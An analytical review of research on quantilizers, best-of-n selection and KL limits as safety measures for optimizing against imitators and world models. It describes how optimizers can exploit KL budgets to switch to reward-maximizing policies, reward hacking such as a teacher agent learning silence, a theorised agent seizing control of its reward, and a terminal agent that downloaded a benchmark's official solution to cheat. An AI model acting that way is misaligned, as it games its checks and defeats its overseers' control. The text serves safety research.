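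*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an example with five possible outputs. The errors are in the score rather than the base distribution, but the probabilities are calculated the same way. One output has a base probability of 0.5% and a true reward of only 0.1 out of 1, yet it has the highest proxy score. Average true reward peaks at 0.68 with best-of-8, which returns this output 4% of the time. With 139 draws, selection returns it half the time, and with 4,096 draws, almost always. If its base probability were one in 200 million, 4,096 draws would return it only 0.002% of the time.

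### How far a search can go

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search can improve on sampling when estimating how often a language model produces a rare kind of output. An event with probability μ takes about 1/μ ordinary samples to appear, so they adjusted a copy of the model's weights by gradient descent until the event became common. They then sampled from the altered copy and weighted each sample by the ratio of its original probability to its new one to correct for the alteration.

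The tests used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, with events as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that concerned the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate were enough to keep 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability.

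Yang and colleagues were measuring risk, but someone maximizing U could use the same access to a model's weights to make rare, high-scoring outputs common. However, the search needs a signal that shows progress before the event has ever occurred. A rival method that repeatedly makes small changes to sampled text found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. A plan whose score doesn't rise until the plan is complete might therefore be as hard to find by search as by sampling.

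The simplest way to restrict a search is to reject any action whose probability under M is below some floor. This excludes very little when the actions are long texts. Suppose human plans are 500 tokens long and M's loss on them averages 2 nats per token. A typical human plan then has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the floor has to be about that low to admit human plans. An inhuman plan with a probability of e⁻⁹⁰⁰ is also above that floor, although no developer would see it in a sample.

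### What a KL limit caps

Developers more often limit the KL divergence of the new policy π from M (the average of ln(π/M) over π's actions), which is stricter than a floor. If a policy always writes the same plan, and that plan has probability e⁻⁹⁰⁰ under M, its divergence from M is 900 nats, so a limit of 10 nats rules it out.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 22,000 actions also has a KL divergence of 10 nats from M, because every action it keeps has a log ratio of ln(1/q). A 10-nat KL limit is less safe than this quantilizer because it caps only the average log ratio, while the quantilizer caps the ratio for each action. Under the KL limit, an optimizer can leave much of its behaviour the same as M's and use the full 10 nats to raise the probability of one action.

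Suppose U is 1 for an action D and 0 for everything else. The best policy under a KL limit takes D with some probability w and otherwise behaves like M. If M(D) = p, its divergence from M is

w ln(w/p) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to 10 nats gives the last column of the table.

| M(D) | Best of 22,000 samples takes D | Quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 takes D | Optimizer with a 10-nat KL limit takes D |
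|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 2.2% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.002% | 0.002% | 52% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | almost 0 | almost 0 | 23% |

The quantilizer's chance of taking D falls in proportion to M(D). When D is very rare, the KL-limited optimizer's chance is roughly 10/ln(1/M(D)), which falls much more slowly as M(D) shrinks. If M takes D once in a billion times, the optimizer makes D about 500 million times as likely.

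The optimizer still takes D often even when it has good alternatives. If M(D) is 10⁻⁹ and another 0.1% of M's output scores 0.9, the best policy under a 10-nat limit takes D about 27% of the time. The table assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy, but a real search may not find it.

The same difference appears in Wahi's five-output example. The strongest KL-regularized policy there is about 2.7 nats from the base and returns the worthless output a third of the time, while a quantilizer at the same distance returns it 11% of the time. The average true rewards are close, 0.40 and 0.43, because the output with the second-highest proxy score is also overrated, and the quantilizer returns that one more often.

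Distance from the base is a poor guide to harm. In another version of Wahi's example, the largest scoring error is on the most common output, and even a small movement away from the base makes the results worse. Wahi also shows that if the score's errors lie in a range of width W, moving K nats from the base can raise the average error by at most W√(K/2). Above 2 nats this bound is uninformative, because it exceeds W and the average error can't rise by more than W anyway.

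A limit on total variation distance would be worse than a KL limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected U gain probability, even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted humans. With a limit of 0.1, an optimizer can move 10% of its probability onto D, however rare D was. A KL limit at least penalizes rarer actions more, and it rules out any action to which the base gives zero probability.

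### A coin that never lands heads

That last protection applies to actions that are impossible under M, not under H. To prove that a policy can be close to M yet infinitely far from H, as mentioned earlier, Cohen and colleagues use a coin. Suppose the trusted coin H never lands heads, the imitator M lands heads 1% of the time, and the new policy π copies M exactly. Then

- KL(H‖M) = −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats
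- KL(π‖M) = 0
- KL(π‖H) is infinite, because it includes the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0).

Training reduces KL(H‖M), and the limit on the optimizer controls KL(π‖M), but the developer cares about KL(π‖H), which they can't measure directly. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations can be used to estimate the divergence of the expert from the new policy, KL(H‖π), but not the reverse, KL(π‖H), which requires knowing how likely the expert is to take the new policy's actions. In the coin example, KL(H‖π) is 0.01 nats, which looks excellent.

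KL(π‖H) is infinite only because H gives heads a probability of exactly zero. If the trusted coin landed heads once in a trillion tosses and π landed heads 1% of the time, the divergence would be only 0.22 nats, even though π would land heads ten billion times as often. Cohen and colleagues describe KL limits as robust because raising the probability of something very unlikely greatly increases the divergence. Making the one-in-a-trillion outcome certain does raise it to 27.6 nats, but making it happen 1% of the time adds very little. So a KL limit can permit a rare catastrophe even when developers measure it from H itself.

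### Why a new event makes an inhuman policy cheap

The coin example shows that a gap between M and H can be exploited, but not that a good imitator would have a useful gap. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues addresses this second question for an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. This predictor treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where its data come from. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The data include a long record of actions by trusted humans, so the predictor's forecast of the next action serves as M.

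The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first action likely to send an email to the White House. Once E happens, there is a policy that achieves almost the highest possible expected U, yet whose total divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most Δ ln 2 nats. Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe E, U and a number that tells a search when a policy is good enough, plus a constant for the search code. (The published statement has Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large, but the proof gives the tighter figure.)

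Let E be the start of the year 2030. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts human actions. Build a companion that makes the same predictions until 2030 and afterwards predicts that the actor will maximize U.
2. The companion is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Before 2030 the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
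4. When 2030 arrives, the companions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the U-maximizing policy gives it.
5. The log ratio of the two probabilities is then never more than Δ ln 2, and neither is its average.

If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give about a billionth of its probability to maximizing U from 2030 onwards, and switching to that policy would carry a penalty of 21 nats. However careful the humans in the record are, the imitator still gives a small probability to their becoming maximizers, as it does to every other simple change of behaviour, because it can't rule these changes out. U determines which of these changes the optimizer uses.

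The optimizer incurs this KL divergence only once, however long it goes on acting. KL divergences add up over time, so an optimizer with no urgent task can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence, until something new happens and then use all the divergence it is allowed on the switch.

Step 4 bounds the ratio for every sequence, not just the average, so the argument also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2^−Δ of complete policies drawn from this imitator has nearly optimal expected U on average. But finding one such policy by sampling would take about a billion draws if Δ is 30 bits, and about 10³⁰ if it is 100 bits. For a search under a KL limit, 100 bits is only 69 nats, so in practice the theorem is a much more serious problem for KL-limited search than for best-of-n.

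The theorem doesn't show that a budget as small as 20 nats fails. Its constant covers the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, which Cohen and colleagues call small, but such code could plausibly take a thousand bits, or 693 nats. Cohen and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that the near-optimal policy does harm. They defend this assumption with the case of an agent that can get the highest reward forever only by seizing control of how people set its reward.

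### Simple new events don't run out

More training data helps little, because it hardly uses up the simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to occur for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event, which takes about as many bits to describe as the number T. Some large numbers have very short descriptions. An agent that has run for a million steps will next reach a power of ten at 10⁷, and writing the exponent 7 takes three bits. After a trillion steps, the next power of ten is 10¹³, and writing 13 takes four bits. A million times as much experience adds only about one bit to the description, so the KL limit can safely rise by only about 0.7 nats.

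Under the proposition, the simplest event could be arbitrarily far in the future, perhaps after the agent has stopped running. The powers of ten partly address this, since the agent always reaches one by the time it is ten times its current age. Simple new events unrelated to step counts also occur in ordinary life. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

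### The cost of silence in a real model

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, using the experiment described earlier. An agent playing a teacher earned reward for positive replies from a student played by Mixtral, and it learned to say nothing. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

The usual way to keep such an agent close to its base model is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each nat of divergence. Cohen and colleagues couldn't get this to work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They instead built the limit into the network. The agent started each episode with a budget of nats and chose what fraction of the remainder it could use on the next token. The log ratio of the token it wrote was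 then subtracted from the budget. The starting budget rose slowly from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of what strong optimization does, but its low reward also shows that a search can fail.

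The agents used most of their budget in the first few replies. An empty line from the teacher is improbable under Mixtral at the start of a conversation, so the first ones use up much of the budget. After several empty lines Mixtral predicts more of them, so further ones use almost none. A budget of 20 nats was enough for both this pattern and the switch to single spacing. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the new spacing or to guarantee that the student would stay silent, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move in that direction.

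A policy that always ends up silent within a 20-nat budget could be exploiting something that happens in as few as one in 485 million of Mixtral's conversations. At that rate, sampling would need about 485 million conversations to produce one example. The agent found the behaviour in 6 million training steps of one token each. It could do so because each additional silence earned some reward and made the next one more probable under Mixtral.

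Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets. Empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, whereas the teacher's lines should have become more normal if the effect depended on divergence per token. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens averages less than 0.04 nats per token, which looks harmless, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

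GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teaching better than either agent's in well over 80% of comparisons, and it preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. It judged Mixtral's teaching more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's in 96.0% of comparisons and than the 10-nat agent's in 71.0%. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but a weak judge can still tell when a teacher has stopped talking.

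The experiment doesn't test one step of the theoretical argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theory, near-optimal policies are simple because "maximize U" is a short instruction. Silence is probably optimal for this reward, but it would be simple even if it weren't. A different reward might have had a complicated best strategy, and the experiment doesn't show that Mixtral would have given that strategy a relatively high probability. The outcome was also bad teaching, not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2025, makes the same central claims in its abstract.

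### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

The most obvious objection is that nobody trains a Solomonoff inductor. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make us wary of systems that approach it. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalize well because they too favour short programs. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a forum post defending research on AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with Solomonoff's predictor, makes a similar case for idealizations. In the comments, its author concedes that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, and so expects only guarantees that survive changes in constant factors to carry over. This is a real weakness in the case for idealizations when the question is whether a KL budget of 20 nats is too large,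 because that budget is a constant.

The proof also depends on exact Bayesian updating, which keeps the ratio of two programs' weights fixed as long as the programs agree. In small-scale experiments, Ujváry et al. (2025), *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, found that transformers, the networks behind current language models, depart from Bayesian inference on unfamiliar prompts. They were less prone than a Bayesian predictor to settle on a single explanation, and they could combine familiar elements in new ways even where the Bayesian answer is undefined. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a transformer. The departure isn't reassuring either, because a model that is slower to settle on one explanation may well leave more probability on the wrong ones.

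There is also evidence that optimizing against an approximate model causes trouble even when no separate score is involved. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin et al., 2025) studied language models that learn by imitating a larger model. When the training dataset was fixed, the smaller model came to exploit the larger one's errors. Generating new data during training largely prevented this, and the diversity of the data was the key factor. These results agree with the theorem that the trouble comes from what the data don't cover, but they are more encouraging about the value of additional data.

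Some researchers credit KL limits with much of the good behaviour of current models. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* observes that older game-playing systems often found bizarre solutions to their objectives, while language models seldom do, and suggests that one reason may be training methods that discourage large changes in a policy. A reply argues that such limits act mainly on sentences, so a model can write long, natural paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating. The silent teacher example supports the reply, because choosing an abnormal plan added a few nats of KL divergence at the start and carrying it out added almost none.

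In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a high-level summary of a conversation would have to look normal, as well as the individual tokens. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student" would presumably stand out. But the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts, so a 10-nat limit on the text already limits every summary to 10 nats. The extra penalty helps only if its limit is much smaller, and the developer would still be comparing the summary with what is normal under M.

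Another reader objected that staying close to human behaviour stops working when someone wants an AI to do what people can't. We can recognize a cure for malaria as good, the reader argued, even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that limit. They propose regularizing to a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, and they expect the result to be decently superhuman at best.

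## Model exploitation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a similar, well-studied problem, except that the learned model describes an environment instead of people. Many robots and game-playing programs plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The planner tries actions in the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and picks the actions with the highest total, called the predicted return. Model exploitation occurs when actions score well because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

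*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment would rank them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. But the definition only requires that a misranked pair exists, so only experiments can show whether a planner will find the pair and how much it will lose.

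### The game without fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the classic example, a controller trained to play a scenario from the video game Doom without playing the game during training. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained networks on them to compress each frame and predict the next frame and whether the player dies. They then tuned the controller's 1,088 parameters with an evolutionary search, using these networks to simulate the game.

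In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in real Doom. The world model learned its simulation from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for movements that random play rarely produces. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to seeing a game engine's memory.

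To remedy this, they made the simulation more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how widely the predicted next frames vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
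| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less.

The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than the top row, the most dramatic result, because the fireballs vanish only when the player moves in particular ways. In the top row, at a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any controller then gets a nearly perfect score in the simulation, so the search has nothing to select for, and the resulting controller plays the real game no better than chance. Similarly, some of an imitator's errors appear in its ordinary samples,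 while others are so rare that they matter only after selection.

Raising the temperature makes a world model's errors harder to exploit, but it doesn't help with an imitator because it makes unlikely actions more common. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, so the imitator of restaurant owners would buy fake reviews 13% of the time instead of 4%.

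### More planning in a current world model

The Doom networks were tiny, but much larger world models are now used to plan from camera images. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation in one of these larger models, on the task of steering a simulated robot through a maze to a place shown in a goal image. The planner starts from random action sequences and adjusts them by gradient descent, in up to 90 steps, to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. Liu and colleagues stopped the planner at several points and ran each resulting plan in the simulator from the same state.

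Across 720 states, the plans' real distance to the goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The distance predicted by the model kept falling throughout, reaching about 6.7 after 90 steps. The gap between the two, which Liu and colleagues call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then compared plans from three sources. At each of 300 states, they took eight from gradient search, eight from recordings of the robot, and eight from a learned proposer. The proposer is a network trained on recorded action sequences, each labelled with the place it reached, to suggest similar sequences for a new goal. The same world model ranked the plans from each source.

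| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Average optimism | Real distance for the top-ranked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Learned proposer | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded and proposed plans fairly well, but it ranked plans that gradient search had optimized against it no better than chance. Part of this drop may come from the similarity of the model's predictions for optimized plans, which makes them harder to rank. That wouldn't explain the model's optimism, which was about fourteen times as high for optimized plans as for proposed ones.

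The proposer is an imitator, and picking its best sample is best-of-n. With 100 samples and no gradient steps, the chosen plans ended 20.2 from the goal on the 720 states, closer than gradient search at any tested stopping point. This supports the earlier conclusion that sampling is safer than searching. But Liu and colleagues measured errors only in the world model's predictions, not how often the proposer suggests actions unlike any in the recordings.

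Other work suggests that exploitation is common but far from universal. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined failed plans in four simulated environments and checked whether the model gave a known solution a better score than the failed plan. If it did, the planner had never tried a good enough plan. This was the usual cause of failure in two environments, one about pushing a block and one about getting past a wall. In the other two, which involve robot arms, the planner usually failed because the model gave a bad plan a better score than the solution.

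In Metaworld, one of the robot-arm environments, the fault lay in the world model's predictions rather than in the scoring rule. The rule scored a success better than a failure 94% of the time when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time when they applied it to the model's predictions of the same outcomes. Guessing would give 50%. A search four times as large brought plans closer to the goal only in environments where the planner had been missing good plans. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations without using the model solved 127, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

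Jia and colleagues also degraded the block-pushing models by storing their weights at lower precision. Before this change, the usual cause of failure was that the search missed good plans; afterward, it was that the model scored plans wrongly. The task and search method did not change, so this is good evidence that the model's accuracy determines whether more planning helps.

Some planners show little sign of exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a gradient-based planner with planners that only sample. All of them were optimistic by nearly the same amount, 2.05 to 2.19 when they planned 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The paper attributes this mainly to a value estimate that is optimistic by design. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns when the task was to swing up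 a jointed arm. It suggests that planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step kept errors from building up. A quantilizer that chooses one long plan and carries it out does not have these protections.

### How far the comparison goes

The parts of a planner and of a quantilizer that uses an imitator correspond roughly as follows.

| Planning in a world model | Quantilizing an imitator |
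|---|---|
| Dynamics error: a wrong prediction of what an action leads to | Imitator error: a wrong probability that a person takes an action |
| Planning effort: the number of plans tried or gradient steps taken | Selection strength, 1/q |
| Predicted return | Proxy utility U |
| Test: carry out the plan and compare | Test: collect more human behaviour and compare |

The third row doesn't show an important difference between a planner's dynamics errors and an imitator's errors. A planner calculates the predicted return from the world model, so a dynamics error is also an error in the score. Jia and colleagues therefore treat it as a case of the optimizer's curse. An imitator's error doesn't change how U ranks actions, so it wouldn't count as exploitation by the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

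The comparison is much closer for an optimizer that searches under a KL penalty. If the penalty is β per nat of divergence from M, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

M(a) × e^(U(a)/β).

Since M(a) equals H(a) times the overstatement ratio, this is the same as

H(a) × e^((U(a) + β ln(M(a)/H(a)))/β).

With a KL penalty, the optimizer therefore behaves as if it had a perfect model of people but a wrong score, which adds a bonus of β times the log of the overstatement ratio. The bonus is 1.39β for fake reviews, which the imitator overstates fourfold, and infinite for an action that people never take. The imitator's error becomes part of what the optimizer maximizes, as an error in the dynamics model does for a planner.

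The more serious difference, in the last row of the table, is that anyone can expose a dynamics error by acting. *DreamTrue* (2026) ran 240 robot action sequences through world models and compared the imagined results with a trusted simulator. The baseline models often showed a grasp succeeding when it had failed, and their estimates of success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model. *Rollback* (2026) replayed recorded robot actions in a world model and found that further training on real recordings cut the average error in its predicted images from 19.5 to 13.0. Ha and Schmidhuber also recommend repeating the cycle for harder tasks, by running the new controller in the real environment and retraining the world model on what happens. Each cycle collects data where the controller has learned to go, which is also where its exploits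 would be.

Carrying out an action doesn't show whether a person would have chosen it. A plan that exploits a world model usually does worse than predicted when someone tries it, but one that exploits an imitator can achieve exactly the score U gave it while causing harm that U doesn't measure. The developer then has no failed prediction to investigate.

People might be able to spot some of these actions. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose repairing world models by showing people two imagined sequences and asking which is more realistic. The wording matters because a person asked which route through a maze is better, rather than which is more realistic, may choose one that passes through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons focused on the moves the model was least certain about raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program that knew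 the true rules made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

The corresponding question for an imitator is whether a person would do this, which is separate from whether it is a good idea. People could easily reject the silent teacher from the KL experiment, but they would have more trouble with a competent plan to hand a task over to a maximizer. Such a plan is rare but, unlike walking through a wall, possible, and a judge has no good way to tell whether one person in ten thousand or one in a billion would choose it.

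### Offline learning with candidates from a behaviour model

Some reinforcement learning methods already select from an imitator. They belong to offline reinforcement learning, where a system has to learn from a fixed record of someone else's actions and can't try out its own. A common approach learns a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s. The training target for each recorded step is

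r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the maximum is dangerous here. It can pick an action a′ that nobody took in situation s′, so the record contains nothing to correct an inflated value, and the inflated value then enters the targets for earlier steps.

BCQ (2019) and EMaQ (2021) address this by training a second network to imitate the recorded behaviour, drawing N actions from it, and taking the maximum value over those actions alone. BCQ also uses another network to adjust each action slightly, while EMaQ leaves the actions unchanged. In EMaQ, N sets the selection strength. With N = 1 it learns the value of plain imitation, and as N grows it approaches the value of the best action the imitator can produce. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for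 Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites both as forerunners of its own method, described later in this section.

N affects the two kinds of error differently. Suppose that all actions are equally good and that each estimated value has fresh, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the best of N = 10 actions then adds 1.54 to the target at each step, as in the optimizer's curse. Because each target includes the inflated values of later steps, the total overestimate grows to 1.54 × γ/(1 − γ), or about 152 when γ is 0.99. It is about 248 with N = 100 and zero with N = 1. Real training is less extreme because the noise isn't fresh at every step, but a modest error in the score can still build up in this way.

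Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1% to an action D that never occurs in the recorded behaviour, and that D has the highest estimated value. Plain imitation takes D at least once in 39% of episodes with 50 decisions. With N = 10, the system takes D in 9.6% of decisions and at least once in 99% of episodes. The imitator is meant to keep the maximum away from actions with unchecked values, but it fails for exactly the actions it wrongly proposes. An uncertainty penalty on the predicted reward, as in the offline method MOPO, addresses the error in the score but does not change D's probability under the imitator.

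Carey says that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) independently rediscovered quantilization as a way to plan with a learned world model, in their case a model of short stretches of movement. Their proxy utility was the performance that the model predicted. Carey adds that they don't analyse in much detail why the method works. Such a planner can suffer from both errors at once, because its score comes from a learned world model and its base distribution comes from recorded behaviour.

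### Carey's three tasks

Carey's experiments are the most direct test of quantilizers in reinforcement learning. He gave each of three simulated tasks a proxy utility he knew was flawed, and compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
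- In Hopper, where the proxy is forward lean, the maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counts points however the player gets them. The maximizer trapped the ball.

Carey plotted results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, training each quantilizer five times. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than the maximizer. But only the 0.01-quantilizer on Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, and larger values of q brought no substantial improvement there. Carey therefore overstates the results in the abstract by writing that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

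The pattern also does not match the theory. Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies, because the hidden part of the objective can only subtract from the score. Quantilization should therefore have done best there, but it did best on Hopper.

Carey names two sources of error that could weaken the guarantee in practice. The quantilizers had only a sample of recordings from the base distribution, and the trained networks only approximated the selected behaviour. Both errors grow as q falls. The top 1% contains about 38 recordings for Hopper, but only 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Pinball, and four games are very little to learn from. This may explain some of the disappointing results, though Carey didn't test it by varying the amount of data.

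Carey's experiments separate the two errors more cleanly than most. The error in the score is deliberate and known, and he selected before training, so selecting by the proxy couldn't favor the network's mistakes. His results therefore show that mild selection can limit the damage from a bad score, but they don't test selection from a learned base distribution.

### Robot policies with a faulty verifier

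Recent work on robot arms samples movements from a learned model and then selects among them. The model is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most such models learn by imitation, as *WoVR* (2026) notes. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew up to 75 short movements from one such model, π0.5, and used a verifier to simulate each one and score it for progress and safety. The robot followed the highest-scoring movement for five control steps before the next selection.

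Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier but not the policy. In one version, the verifier's object positions were off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, its simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. They ran 60 cases ten times each, with tasks such as moving objects without touching obstacles or a simulated human hand.

| Setting, all 60 cases | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
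|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, selection still helped with a faulty verifier, but it gave only about half the gain in safe completions and a fifth of the reduction in violations. Because the policy was the same throughout, the shortfall is due to the verifier's score.

In some tasks, the robot succeeded less often with more candidates. When the verifier misjudged positions, the robot completed a soda-handover task 50% of the time with 5 candidates and 10% with 75. On the hardest tasks near a human hand, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they show the effect, and the samples are small (10 episodes for each soda figure and 50 for each human-hand figure),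 so chance could account for some of the drops.

Their count of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and repeated the choice with only the first 5 candidates, then with more, up to all 75. Each time they discarded every candidate the verifier predicted to be unsafe and kept the best of the rest. The number of decisions where the chosen movement was in fact unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The verifier had rated all of these movements safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

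Khattar and colleagues also tried a weaker form of selection, choosing at random among the 75 candidates with more weight on higher scores, which helped somewhat. With the over-responsive arm, one such setting raised safe completions from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The best setting varied with the type of error, and the improvement was small when the verifier misjudged positions.

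The results with the perfect verifier give a little information about the imitator. If π0.5 often proposed harmful movements that scored well, selecting the best of 75 with correct scores should have exposed the problem, but violations fell by more than half. This is reassuring only about harms the score includes, because the perfect verifier penalizes every violation the study counts. The concern about quantilizers is harm that U leaves out. Khattar and colleagues also didn't measure whether the people who demonstrated the tasks would ever have made the selected movements.

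### Language-model agents that choose at every turn

Bhandari and colleagues studied a similar method in language models that carry out tasks on the command line. At each turn, one model, the generator, proposes 4 or 8 commands, and a second model, the selector, picks the one most likely to make real progress. They tested two generators, Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, on the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. With 8 proposals per turn, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for Qwen and from 73.3% to 76.7% for K2-Horizon. K2-Horizon did slightly better with 4 proposals, at 77.9%.

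A selector that rewards apparent progress might favour cheating, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution. Bhandari and colleagues used another language model, which could search the files and run commands, to check all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating. It flagged 17 of them, or 0.9% of those made without selection and 0.7% of those made with it. The number flagged fell from 9 with 4 proposals to 4 with 8 proposals.

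This is a counterexample to the idea that selection always amplifies bad behaviour. If cheating depended on a single turn and the selector always preferred it, choosing from 8 proposals would have raised the rate from 0.9% to about 7%. The judge would then have flagged nearly 70 of the 939 successful attempts with 8 proposals, instead of 4. Selection was also much stronger over a whole attempt than on a single turn. An attempt took about 34 turns, so one particular sequence of commands could in principle become 8³⁴, or about 10³⁰, times as likely.

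The selector seems to have ranked most of the generator's errors low. It avoided empty or malformed commands, and on a set of harder tasks, attempts that kept repeating a failed command became 14 to 18 percentage points less common. Selection removes errors like these, as it does garbled text.

This evidence has limits. The selectors were more capable than the generators, so the score was probably better than a typical proxy utility. The judge looked for cheating in successful attempts, which measures error in the score, but didn't check whether a human programmer would have typed the selected commands. The generators are also almost certainly not plain imitators of people, since models of this kind usually go through much further training. Finally, a rate that stays below 1% with 8 proposals is weak evidence about what happens under much stronger selection.

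In one of the 17 flagged attempts, the selector led the agent to cheat. The task was ambiguous, and at turn 21 one of the proposed commands tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository. The selector picked it on the grounds that the code there probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept choosing commands that downloaded the repository and read the official solution. The selector could choose the shortcut only after the generator proposed it, but one proposal was enough because looking up the answer was the fastest way to make progress.

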